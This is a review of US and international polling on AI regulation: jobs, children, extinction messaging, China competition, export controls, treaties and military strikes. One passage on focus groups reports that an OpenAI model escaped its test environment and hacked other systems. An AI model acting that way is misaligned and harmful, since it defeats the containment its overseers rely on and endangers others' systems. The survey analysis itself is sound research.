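The AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, published in October, shows how often the two concerns go together. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If both figures are 80%, at least

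80 + 80 − 100 = 60%

of adults gave high importance to both. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

Only about half of people gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized human control and workers, but Democrats were more likely to consider environmental harm very important. A campaign about AI's energy use might therefore be more partisan than one about jobs, unless it focused on electricity bills.

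Concern about jobs is widespread in other polls too. Verasight's 2026 survey found it among 78% of Americans, its most consistent result across groups. People worry more about the country than about themselves. Blue Rose Research found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

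Even the 56% may be inflated. In the same survey, only 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the 56% shouldn't be the higher figure. Mentioning AI may make people express more worry than they would otherwise feel. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of the employed people it surveyed worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI.

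### Which harms motivate people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

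This method ranks messages only against each other, so the message in last place could still persuade many people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. People picked two of the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often, which would have given the theme an average of zero, but one strange message about an AI therapist pulled it down. A better-written message about losing control might have changed the order near the bottom, though probably not at the top.

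The research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act.

| Theme | American ranking, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not included | 100 |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
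| Children | Second | Not included |
| Relationships | Not included | 38 |
| Extinction or existential risk | Last | 14 |

The two tests agree more than their different top results suggest, because the American test included no messages about the environment. In both, jobs scored well above extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled the index so that its highest value was 100. If so, the index is better evidence of how the harms rank than of how many more people each one would persuade.

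People can also worry about a harm without being willing to act on it. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, Trippenbach and colleagues found slightly more concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but relationships came well behind jobs in the British trial. In American focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

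Stories about harm to children may raise more interest in regulation than warnings about extinction do. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. These searches don't show what kind of regulation people want, though a parent reacting to the stories was probably thinking about chatbots.

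Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages do poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced. The first reason looks weaker after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people who read about existential risk took it somewhat more seriously instead of dismissing it.

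A longer discussion can also change minds, at least among people who chose to attend one. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among 89 people surveyed before and after, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The survey had no control group, most of the public would never attend such an event, and people who had just heard the book's argument may have felt some pressure to agree with it.

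The lack of a precedent seems to matter more than fear of death. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to messages as they heard them. In July the message cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the warnings as implausible.

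Engagious gives no numbers, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits an exception that Trippenbach and colleagues make for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They think the film influenced the public because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Once something similar has happened, even on a small scale, a catastrophic risk starts to look like a present harm, and campaigners may not have to choose between the two.

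### A pause or narrower rules

None of these tests compared how messages about jobs, children, energy and loss of control affect support for a pause, licensing or a ban. They mostly measured which messages people found compelling or whether people would act, so other evidence is needed to link the messages to policy support.

An American experiment from May 2024 suggests that reading about present harms can lower support for AI development in general. Some participants read a mock news article about AI's risks, including students who never learn to write and growing surveillance. Others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article about risks reduced support for further development by 0.67 points but raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development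 by 0.24 and did not significantly reduce support for regulation.

The first effect is less certain than it looks. The published text gives the same two coefficients, −0.67 and +0.24, for a different question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This left 877 and 829 people in the article groups, compared with 1,330 in the control group, which had no article to read. Those who remained in the article groups were probably more careful readers. A person can also oppose further development without wanting the government to stop it.

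Messages about AI's energy use change people's beliefs more than their support for policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, to read about its energy use and emissions, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the message about energy use made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative, but it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of about 42 in the control group. It also made people's view of AI's impact on humanity 10.5 points more negative, so concern about one harm spread to AI as a whole. But the survey asked about environmental regulation, which a company could satisfy by using cleaner electricity while still training more powerful models.

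Opposition to data centers rose sharply during 2026, but demand for AI regulation did not rise to match in the Annenberg surveys. This suggests, like the laboratory evidence, that concern about a local harm does not easily become support for AI regulation in general.

Concern about jobs could lead more naturally to support for a pause, because more powerful models might replace more workers. Yet Heinrich and Witko found that news about job replacement had only a modest average effect on support for regulation. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from job losses, 54% wanted it to make sure there were new jobs, 17% wanted direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. Slowing AI was not among the options, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would rather prevent job losses than get help after them.

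Concern about children has the weakest logical connection to a pause. Stopping the development of more powerful models would leave existing chatbots available, and frontier development could continue under a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Legislators could pass such a ban and consider AI dealt with, in which case concern about present harms would distract from catastrophic risks.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that narrow laws can grow. In Britain, concern about children on social media helped produce the Online Safety Act. One case that raised concern was the death of Molly Russell, which a coroner attributed partly to online content. The government later extended the act to AI chatbots. This is a good example of a specific harm leading to a broad law, but the act governs how online services treat their users. Extending it from social media to chatbots is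 a much smaller step than using it to stop a company from training a model.

What people fear may affect support for a pause more than support for other rules. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk strongly predicted support for slowing and banning AI, but their index combined extinction with more ordinary harm, so we can't tell which was responsible. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause, but for regulation, it seemed even more important to convince people that the rules would work. The dissertation did not compare existential risk with present harms, and people who already favored a pause may have reacted with more fear.

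The Engagious focus groups support the same conclusion. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures in the firm's final script included government testing, incident reporting and an off switch, but no pause or ban. Worry about jobs, children or electricity may be enough to win support for rules like these, but support for a pause probably depends more on believing that the next generation of AI could be dangerous.

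## Restricting developers in other countries

A pause or licensing requirement that binds only American companies leaves developers in China and elsewhere free to continue. Opponents of regulation cite this as a reason to avoid such rules, while some supporters conclude that the rules must also cover foreign developers. Polls suggest that the prospect of losing to China lowers Americans' support for limits on AI, though a majority usually still supports them. Americans solidly support export controls and support shared international standards somewhat less. There is almost no evidence on public support for sanctions, sabotage or military force.

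### Whether fear of China weakens support for rules at home

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. In the undated poll, probably from 2023 or 2024, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat from China, 50% still preferred limits, but 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

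The same people answered both times, so chance differences between samples can't explain the change. But the poll gave them a reason to change their minds in only one direction, and some may have done so because the pollster seemed to expect it. The effect could be smaller in a real debate, where supporters of limits would reply.

Two surveys about AI weapons found shifts similar in size to the one for AI development in general. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, but 53% did if other countries developed them first. In an older Brookings survey, the same condition raised support from 30% to 45%. It is a little surprising that the shift was no larger for weapons, since an army without them might lose a war.

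Most of the rules that 65% to 75% of Americans support would still have majority support after losing about 15 points. Trade-off questions tend to confirm this. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might cede the American lead to China, and most preferred the stricter rules. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with this trade-off. The firm's summary gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow.

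The Politico Poll of September 2026 found less support for restriction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The two polls are compatible, because a company can obey stricter rules and keep its lead, whereas slowing down makes falling behind much more likely. The argument about falling behind China may therefore reduce support for a pause more than support for testing or licensing.

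Question wording can also make concern about rivals a reason for caution. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute survey reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters didn't have to choose between caution and national security.

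One reason the China argument doesn't persuade more people is that many don't consider American leadership vital. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The share who answered "extremely" or "very" was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and higher among people 65 and over (56%) than adults under 30 (26%).

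Wanting to lead in AI and wanting to restrict it can go together. In the 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, older Americans were slightly more supportive of slowing AI and banning some of it, yet they are now the age group that cares most about leading.

Many Americans also doubt that the United States leads China in AI. In the Pew survey, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. A warning that regulation would give up the US lead may have little effect on people who think China is already ahead, although it could also make them more anxious to catch up.

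RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring survey in which 37% rated the importance of American leadership at ten on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72% rated it at six or more. The 37% is closer to Pew's 43%. The 72% seems to contradict Pew, but it includes people who answered six, which is barely above the midpoint.

People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead comes from views of China rather than from fears about AI. If so, better information about AI would do little to change how people respond to the China argument.

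The same survey asked about oversight, and Sargent and colleagues found that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or higher. At least

72 + 78 − 100 = 50%

of Americans therefore gave high ratings to both leadership and oversight.

Americans seem to have combined competition and cooperation in this way even before ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the two countries. One group then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead. Another read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

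Respondents then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but had no clear effect on agreement with cooperation. The article about staying ahead had no clear effect on either rating, and neither did Hawking's warning, which was nearly the same as Musk's. One clear effect in six comparisons is weak evidence that such warnings work.

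People's ratings of investing in military AI barely predicted their ratings of cooperating with China (the correlation was −0.05). The public didn't see the two as opposites, although politicians often present them that way.

Even people who work in national security may have reservations about racing to lead in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of the current and former officials, officers and other security professionals surveyed thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the maximum they would accept for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

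### International agreements

Working with other countries on shared standards is the mildest way to restrict foreign developers, but it had the least support of the eight proposals that voters could support or oppose in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Voters favored it by 55% to 26%, with 19% unsure. Republicans favored it by only 49% to 33%.

The opposing argument may explain this weak result. Voters read that an agreement could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Someone who wants strict rules for everyone has a good reason to reject an agreement that leaves out the main rival. The supporters' argument was only about coordinating with allies, so it didn't address this objection.

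A treaty with an enforcer can be more popular. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents first considered several arguments, including one that enemies who kept such weapons could gain the upper hand. Most favored the treaty even though 60% to 64% found the arguments against it convincing.

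That result may not apply to frontier models. A weapon that chooses its own targets has an obvious victim, and governments have banned weapons before. A powerful chatbot is also a product that people use, so a treaty limiting it would affect them directly.

The best evidence on how an agreement's design affects public support is an unpublished experiment. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports preliminary results from a survey of 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance that varied at random in four features: how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal, how it was enforced and what it covered.

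The number of participating countries mattered most. People preferred agreements that covered more of the world's 195 countries, with options ranging from 40 to 160. They also favored some kinds of enforcement over none, so the prospect of outside enforcement evidently doesn't deter most people. In every country surveyed, respondents preferred the United Nations as leader over the European Union, China, the United States, and India together with Brazil.

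Americans may prefer to regulate AI themselves but still consider the United Nations the least objectionable leader if there has to be a global agreement. This could reconcile the preference for the UN with Navigator's October 2026 poll, in which only 21% of Americans put an international body, such as one run by the UN, among their three most trusted regulators. Respondents to that poll could also choose independent experts or a new American agency.

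The proposals that Gallego and colleagues tested covered subjects such as personal data, discrimination and autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general. None was an agreement to stop AI development, and none specified a penalty for a country that broke the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that would go much further, with a coalition led by the United States and China limiting the scale of AI training and dangerous research until development can proceed safely.

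Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposal because the US and Chinese governments don't trust each other. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents also did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Support for a halt may therefore depend heavily on whether people believe inspectors could catch cheating, but pollsters apparently haven't asked about this.

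### What people in China think

Most of the data on China come from unusual samples. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI. Of these students, 35% supported the pause, 43% opposed it and 21% were neutral or uncertain. A year earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that 51% of American adults supported a similar pause.

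The students were much more favorable to regulation, and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Corvino and Li also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing. In that survey, 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 91% supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

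Americans also prefer rules on AI to a halt in its development, but the gap in support is wider in these Chinese surveys. Low perceived danger may be part of the reason. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, and in Western data such fears correlate much more strongly with support for slowing AI than with support for having some rules.

Most students also seemed to favor cooperation. Asked whether AI would be developed safely "without cooperation between China and the United States", 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. Students who expected AI to be unsafe under any circumstances would also have disagreed, but they were probably few, since 80% thought AI would do more good than harm.

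Elite students can't represent the country. They also had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made them cautious about political questions. Corvino and Li point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's positions. The question about a pause is less exposed to this problem, though students may still have hesitated to oppose a technology their leaders promote.

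More recent surveys include ordinary adults. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, China was among the countries where people agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, although Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* compares parallel American and Chinese surveys. People in both countries trusted their own government most to govern AI and the other country's government least.

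An agreement led by either power would thus start with little trust from the other's public. People in third countries may not be keen on American or Chinese leadership either. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which more people trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, though they tended to trust their own country most.

None of these surveys asked Chinese respondents about restricting American developers, or how they would react to American restrictions on their own.

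### Export controls

Americans have consistently supported keeping AI technology from rival countries. The last column of the table leaves out people who weren't sure.

| Poll | Date | Measure | For | Against | For, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Corvino and Li | October 2023 | Disapprove of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China | 71% | 18% | 80% |
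| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | June 2024 | Make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries | 63% | 14% | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64% | 16% | 80% |

Axios (2024) reports another poll in which a similar share, 62%, supported a ban on exporting AI products to hostile countries. Support hardly changes whether the measure covers one company's chips or all AI software and hardware. As with pauses, most people seem to be reacting to the general idea of a restriction.

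American Compass (2026), a think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, tested whether people would still support a ban when offered a compromise. In May 2026, it had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans whether the United States should sell AI chips to China or prohibit their sale. YouGov then added the option of selling China only chips a year or two behind the best. After both questions, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell only the older chips and 9% would sell the most advanced ones.

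The chip ban kept majority support when people could choose something milder, whereas support for the ban on more powerful AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll fell to 21%. Question order may explain part of the difference. Most people had already chosen to prohibit sales before they heard about the compromise, and some may have wanted to stay consistent. The introduction also favored a ban, because it included a rebuttal to the main argument for sales, claiming that China would never let an American company control its market.

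It probably matters more that most Americans would not notice any harm from a ban on selling chips to China, which mainly hurts chipmakers and Chinese customers. A ban on more powerful AI, however, would deny most Americans better products.

Export controls also appeal to people with opposite views of AI. People who want the United States to win the race can support them because they slow China down, and people who fear advanced AI can support them because they limit how many developers can build it. American Compass asked people who wanted to ban some or all sales which argument they found most compelling. Of those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Another 18% chose China's record of taking technology from American companies, 17% chose the argument about building the biggest possible lead, and 21% found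 none of the arguments good.

The most popular argument combines fear of AI with fear of the Chinese government, so we can't tell how many of these people would also want to restrict American developers. Republicans supported a complete ban more than Democrats did (67% to 50%), although Democrats usually support restricting AI at home more than Republicans do. This suggests that views of China matter a lot.

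Support for the ban also differed by age. Among baby boomers, 69% supported it, compared with 39% of Generation Z, though the survey included only 122 people from Generation Z. Younger Americans also view trade with China more favorably. If they keep that view as they get older, support for export controls could fall even as fear of AI grows.

### Sanctions and sabotage

There is much less evidence on measures other than export controls. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 survey included the broadest question about stopping foreign developers. According to TIME, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop powerful AI from being built anywhere, through safety limits and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The remaining 27% chose neither.

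The question doesn't specify how the United States would enforce restrictions on a company in Shanghai. Different respondents might have pictured a treaty, a cutoff of chips or a military threat. The wording is also inconsistent, since testing requirements would normally allow a country to build a system that passed the tests. The 50% therefore measures support for a goal and for using American strength to reach it, but not which means people would accept.

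The alternative offered probably affected the result too, because voters who disliked the idea of a race could choose only that alternative or "not sure". In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries. This is some evidence that a specific and fairly mild form of pressure is more popular than an open-ended promise to stop everyone, though the two questions had different formats.

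None of these polls covers economic sanctions against foreign AI developers. The closest evidence suggests that public support for them may be limited. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American Compass asked whether he should seek more economic cooperation with China or take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Respondents preferred cooperation by 66% to 12%.

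American Compass identified 39% of its sample as the strongest critics of China, who saw it as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Even this group preferred more cooperation, by 55% to 24%. Change Research found in 2025 that most voters supported slowing China's AI development, but that question was about an aim rather than a way to achieve it. Americans seem willing to deny China a particular technology without wanting a wider economic conflict, so sanctions limited to a few AI laboratories might be more popular than sanctions on Chinese trade more broadly.

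None of the polls cover sabotage, such as a cyberattack that corrupts a model during training or physical damage to a data center. People might find sabotage easier to accept than an air strike because it need not kill anyone, but they might also expect China to retaliate against American data centers, power grids or hospitals. The existing data don't show which consideration would matter more.

### Military force

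Two very small experiments asked people to imagine ordering a military strike on China because of AI. They tested whether imagining a crisis would change people's views on international cooperation, and were not designed to measure support for war.

The first experiment had 42 participants from an online community that often discusses AI risk. About half read a scenario in which they were president of the United States and a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Within days or weeks, China would give the AI control of the country's systems, including the military. No further reliable intelligence would arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. In this group, 38% authorized the strike.

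If 21 people read the scenario, 38% is eight people. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 21) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points in either direction. The participants were nothing like a random sample, so the true figure for Americans could easily fall outside that range.

In the second study, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized a strike. Its 79 American respondents were split between two experiments, and only one, with about 40 people, included the strike. If half of those 40 read the scenario and were evenly divided by ideology, the percentages represent nine out of ten conservatives and two out of ten liberals.

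A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even among 20 people. But its size is very uncertain. The same calculation, applied to the difference between two groups, gives a range from about 40 points upward. The few conservatives who signed up may also differ from conservatives in general.

The first experiment's scenario was one-sided, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. It did not mention how many people a strike would kill, whether China might respond with nuclear weapons, or how likely the intelligence was to be wrong. It also offered no alternative, such as negotiation or a cyberattack. The advisers were unanimous, which put pressure on participants to agree, whereas a real president would hear objections and the public would hear politicians argue.

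The extreme stakes probably raised support as well. In experiments about nuclear weapons with nearly 3,000 Americans, people appalled by a strike that killed thousands could come to accept it when the alternative was an attack that killed millions. People may reason the same way when a scenario presents a foreign AI as a threat to their nation's existence.

Many people who would order a strike in an emergency might still welcome an agreement that made one unnecessary. In the second study, both groups supported international cooperation to a similar degree. Respondents as a whole gave a joint international AI project an average rating between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7 when comparing it with a competitive race.

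Polls on a possible war over Taiwan show that estimates of public support can be unstable even for a conflict Americans have heard about for years. Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025) reports that 60% would support committing American forces if China invaded. *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (Boyer, 2026) reports that another poll, about five months later, found less than 40% support for using force to protect the island. A strike on an AI laboratory would be much less familiar, and the United States would be attacking first.

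### An analogy from nuclear weapons

Research on preventive strikes against nuclear programs can suggest which features of a target affect public support, but it can't show what percentage of people would support coercive measures over AI. For a 2013 paper, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied details about the country, including whether it was a democracy.

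In both countries, support for a strike was more than ten points lower when the target was a democracy. People saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less of a threat and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Different expectations about the negative consequences of a strike or its chances of success explained little of the gap.

If the analogy holds, support would depend partly on who is building the system, and Americans would be more willing to attack an AI project in China than an identical one in France. The polls on chip exports are consistent with this, since the most popular argument for a complete ban was about authoritarian governments having dangerous technology.

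The result explains why people treat democracies differently, but the expected losses from a war can still affect support for attacking any country. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) describes a large literature in which American support for war follows its expected losses and gains. Both would be harder to judge for an attack on an AI project than for one on a nuclear site, because developers can copy a trained model to other data centers before or after the attack.

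A poll about North Korea comes closer to the situation with China, because the target already had nuclear weapons. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) cites a survey of 3,000 Americans about how to respond to a North Korean test of a long-range missile. Most people did not want a preemptive strike of any kind. Among the large minority who did, many still supported it after reading that American nuclear weapons would kill a million civilians.

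That minority might also support a strike on a foreign AI project, regardless of the casualties. Everyone else could oppose a strike on China more strongly than they opposed one on North Korea, because China has many more nuclear weapons and a much better chance of reaching American cities with them.

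## How durable the support is

Majority support for restricting AI would be of little use to legislators if it faded within months, didn't survive counterarguments or personal sacrifice, or never influenced a vote. Americans' concern about AI has stayed high since 2023, and support for a mandatory testing rule stayed at about 80% after people read five arguments against it. Pollsters have hardly tested whether people would still support restrictions if they had to give something up. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and the November 2026 elections produced a clear result on data centers but not on AI policy.

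### Concern about AI since 2021

Only questions that pollsters repeat word for word can measure a trend. Pew has the longest series, on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports its results up to June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a shorter series, run with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University has asked since April 2025 about harm from AI in people's day-to-day lives.

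| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | – | – | – | 69% | 74% |

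Concern about AI in Pew's surveys jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has barely changed since. Gallup's respondents grew less negative for two years, then returned almost exactly to their starting point. It's unclear why Gallup's results varied so much more than Pew's. Perhaps people who find AI useful judge it less harmful but feel just as uneasy about it.

Some of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise came from people who previously had no opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%.

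Of these questions, Quinnipiac's on regulation comes closest to measuring support for restrictions, though it doesn't specify what kind of regulation. Among people with an opinion, demand for regulation rose from 82% to 85% over that year. That change is too small to distinguish from sampling error, so demand was at least steady.

### What a steady total can hide

The 52% who were concerned in Pew's 2023 survey need not be the same people as the 52% in 2026. In principle, 48% of adults could have become concerned while another 48% stopped being concerned, without changing the total.

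The results by age suggest that many people did change their minds. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Aging explains only a little of this. About a fifth of the people aged 50 to 64 in 2026 had been in the next younger group three years earlier, where 48% were concerned. If everyone had kept their 2023 opinion, concern among people aged 50 to 64 would have been about

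0.8 × 59 + 0.2 × 48 ≈ 57%

instead of 47%. New adults can't explain the rise among the young either. They made up about a quarter of the under-30s in 2026, and if the rest had not changed their minds, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be concerned.

The total also doesn't show that the gap between the parties closed. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis, reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but that the two were nearly level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%.

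Counting how many people changed their minds requires surveying the same people more than once. Quinnipiac calls a new random sample each time. Pew Research Center draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could count changes among members who answered in more than one year, but McClain and Park report only each year's totals. Those totals are also slightly less comparable over time because Pew surveyed the panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since included telephone interviews.

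No published study appears to have followed the same people's support for a pause, a license or a ban over months or years. This gap matters because if 65% of people support a pause in two successive polls, the share who supported it both times could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. A legislator could count on a stable majority if the share were 65%, but if it were 30%, most people would have changed their position between polls, perhaps in response to the week's news.

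### The surge of attention in September 2026

In September 2026, warnings about AI escaping human control became a major political story. At the end of the month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. The 30% matches the upper end of earlier estimates of support for a halt when the question also offers a milder option.

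These numbers are large, but without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the news in September changed anything. Quinnipiac did repeat its question about harm in daily life, and 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March, so the news had no visible effect on that opinion. But people could easily start to fear losing control of AI without changing their answer to a question about daily life. Even after a month of warnings about losing control, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

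Concern about extinction was also growing before September. YouGov, which first asked its question about this in 2023, reported an increase after March 2025. Most of the growth since 2023 seems to have been on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (from 45% to 44%). If support for restrictions follows the same pattern, it could grow overall but become more partisan, and so easier to reverse when power changes hands.

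The wave of warnings in 2023 is the best precedent. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point increase in the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. In early April, days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. In November, YouGov (2023) found that 43% were. Concern therefore mostly lasted through the year, although the American polling began too late to show how much the letter had raised it.

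Nobody can yet say whether the concern of September 2026 will last as well. The simplest check would be for Quinnipiac to ask its questions on human survival and the pace of AI development again in 2027, after news coverage has turned to other subjects.

### Support after hearing both sides

Most polls ask for people's opinions before they have heard much debate. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland first takes respondents through a short version of the debate. They read a briefing on the issue and a specific proposal, then rate how convincing they find each argument for and against it. They then rate how acceptable the proposal is and decide whether they favor it.

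The Program for Public Consultation's AI survey measured support for a rule called pre-testing. Before a company could release an AI program for general use that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, the program would have to pass tests for legal compliance, security and bias, run by the government or an approved outside organization. This is a form of licensing, and the proposal explicitly allows officials to refuse approval. In February 2024, 81% of respondents were in favor, including 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

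The Program for Public Consultation repeated the survey in July and August 2025 with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, and 79% were in favor. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, lists how many people found each argument convincing.

| Argument | Very or somewhat convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: AI errors have already done serious harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | 47% |
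| For: companies cut corners on safety, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 40% |
| For: government should prevent harm in advance, as it does with drugs | 83% | 39% |
| For: companies have used AI to harm customers, such as by denying insurance claims | 82% | 45% |
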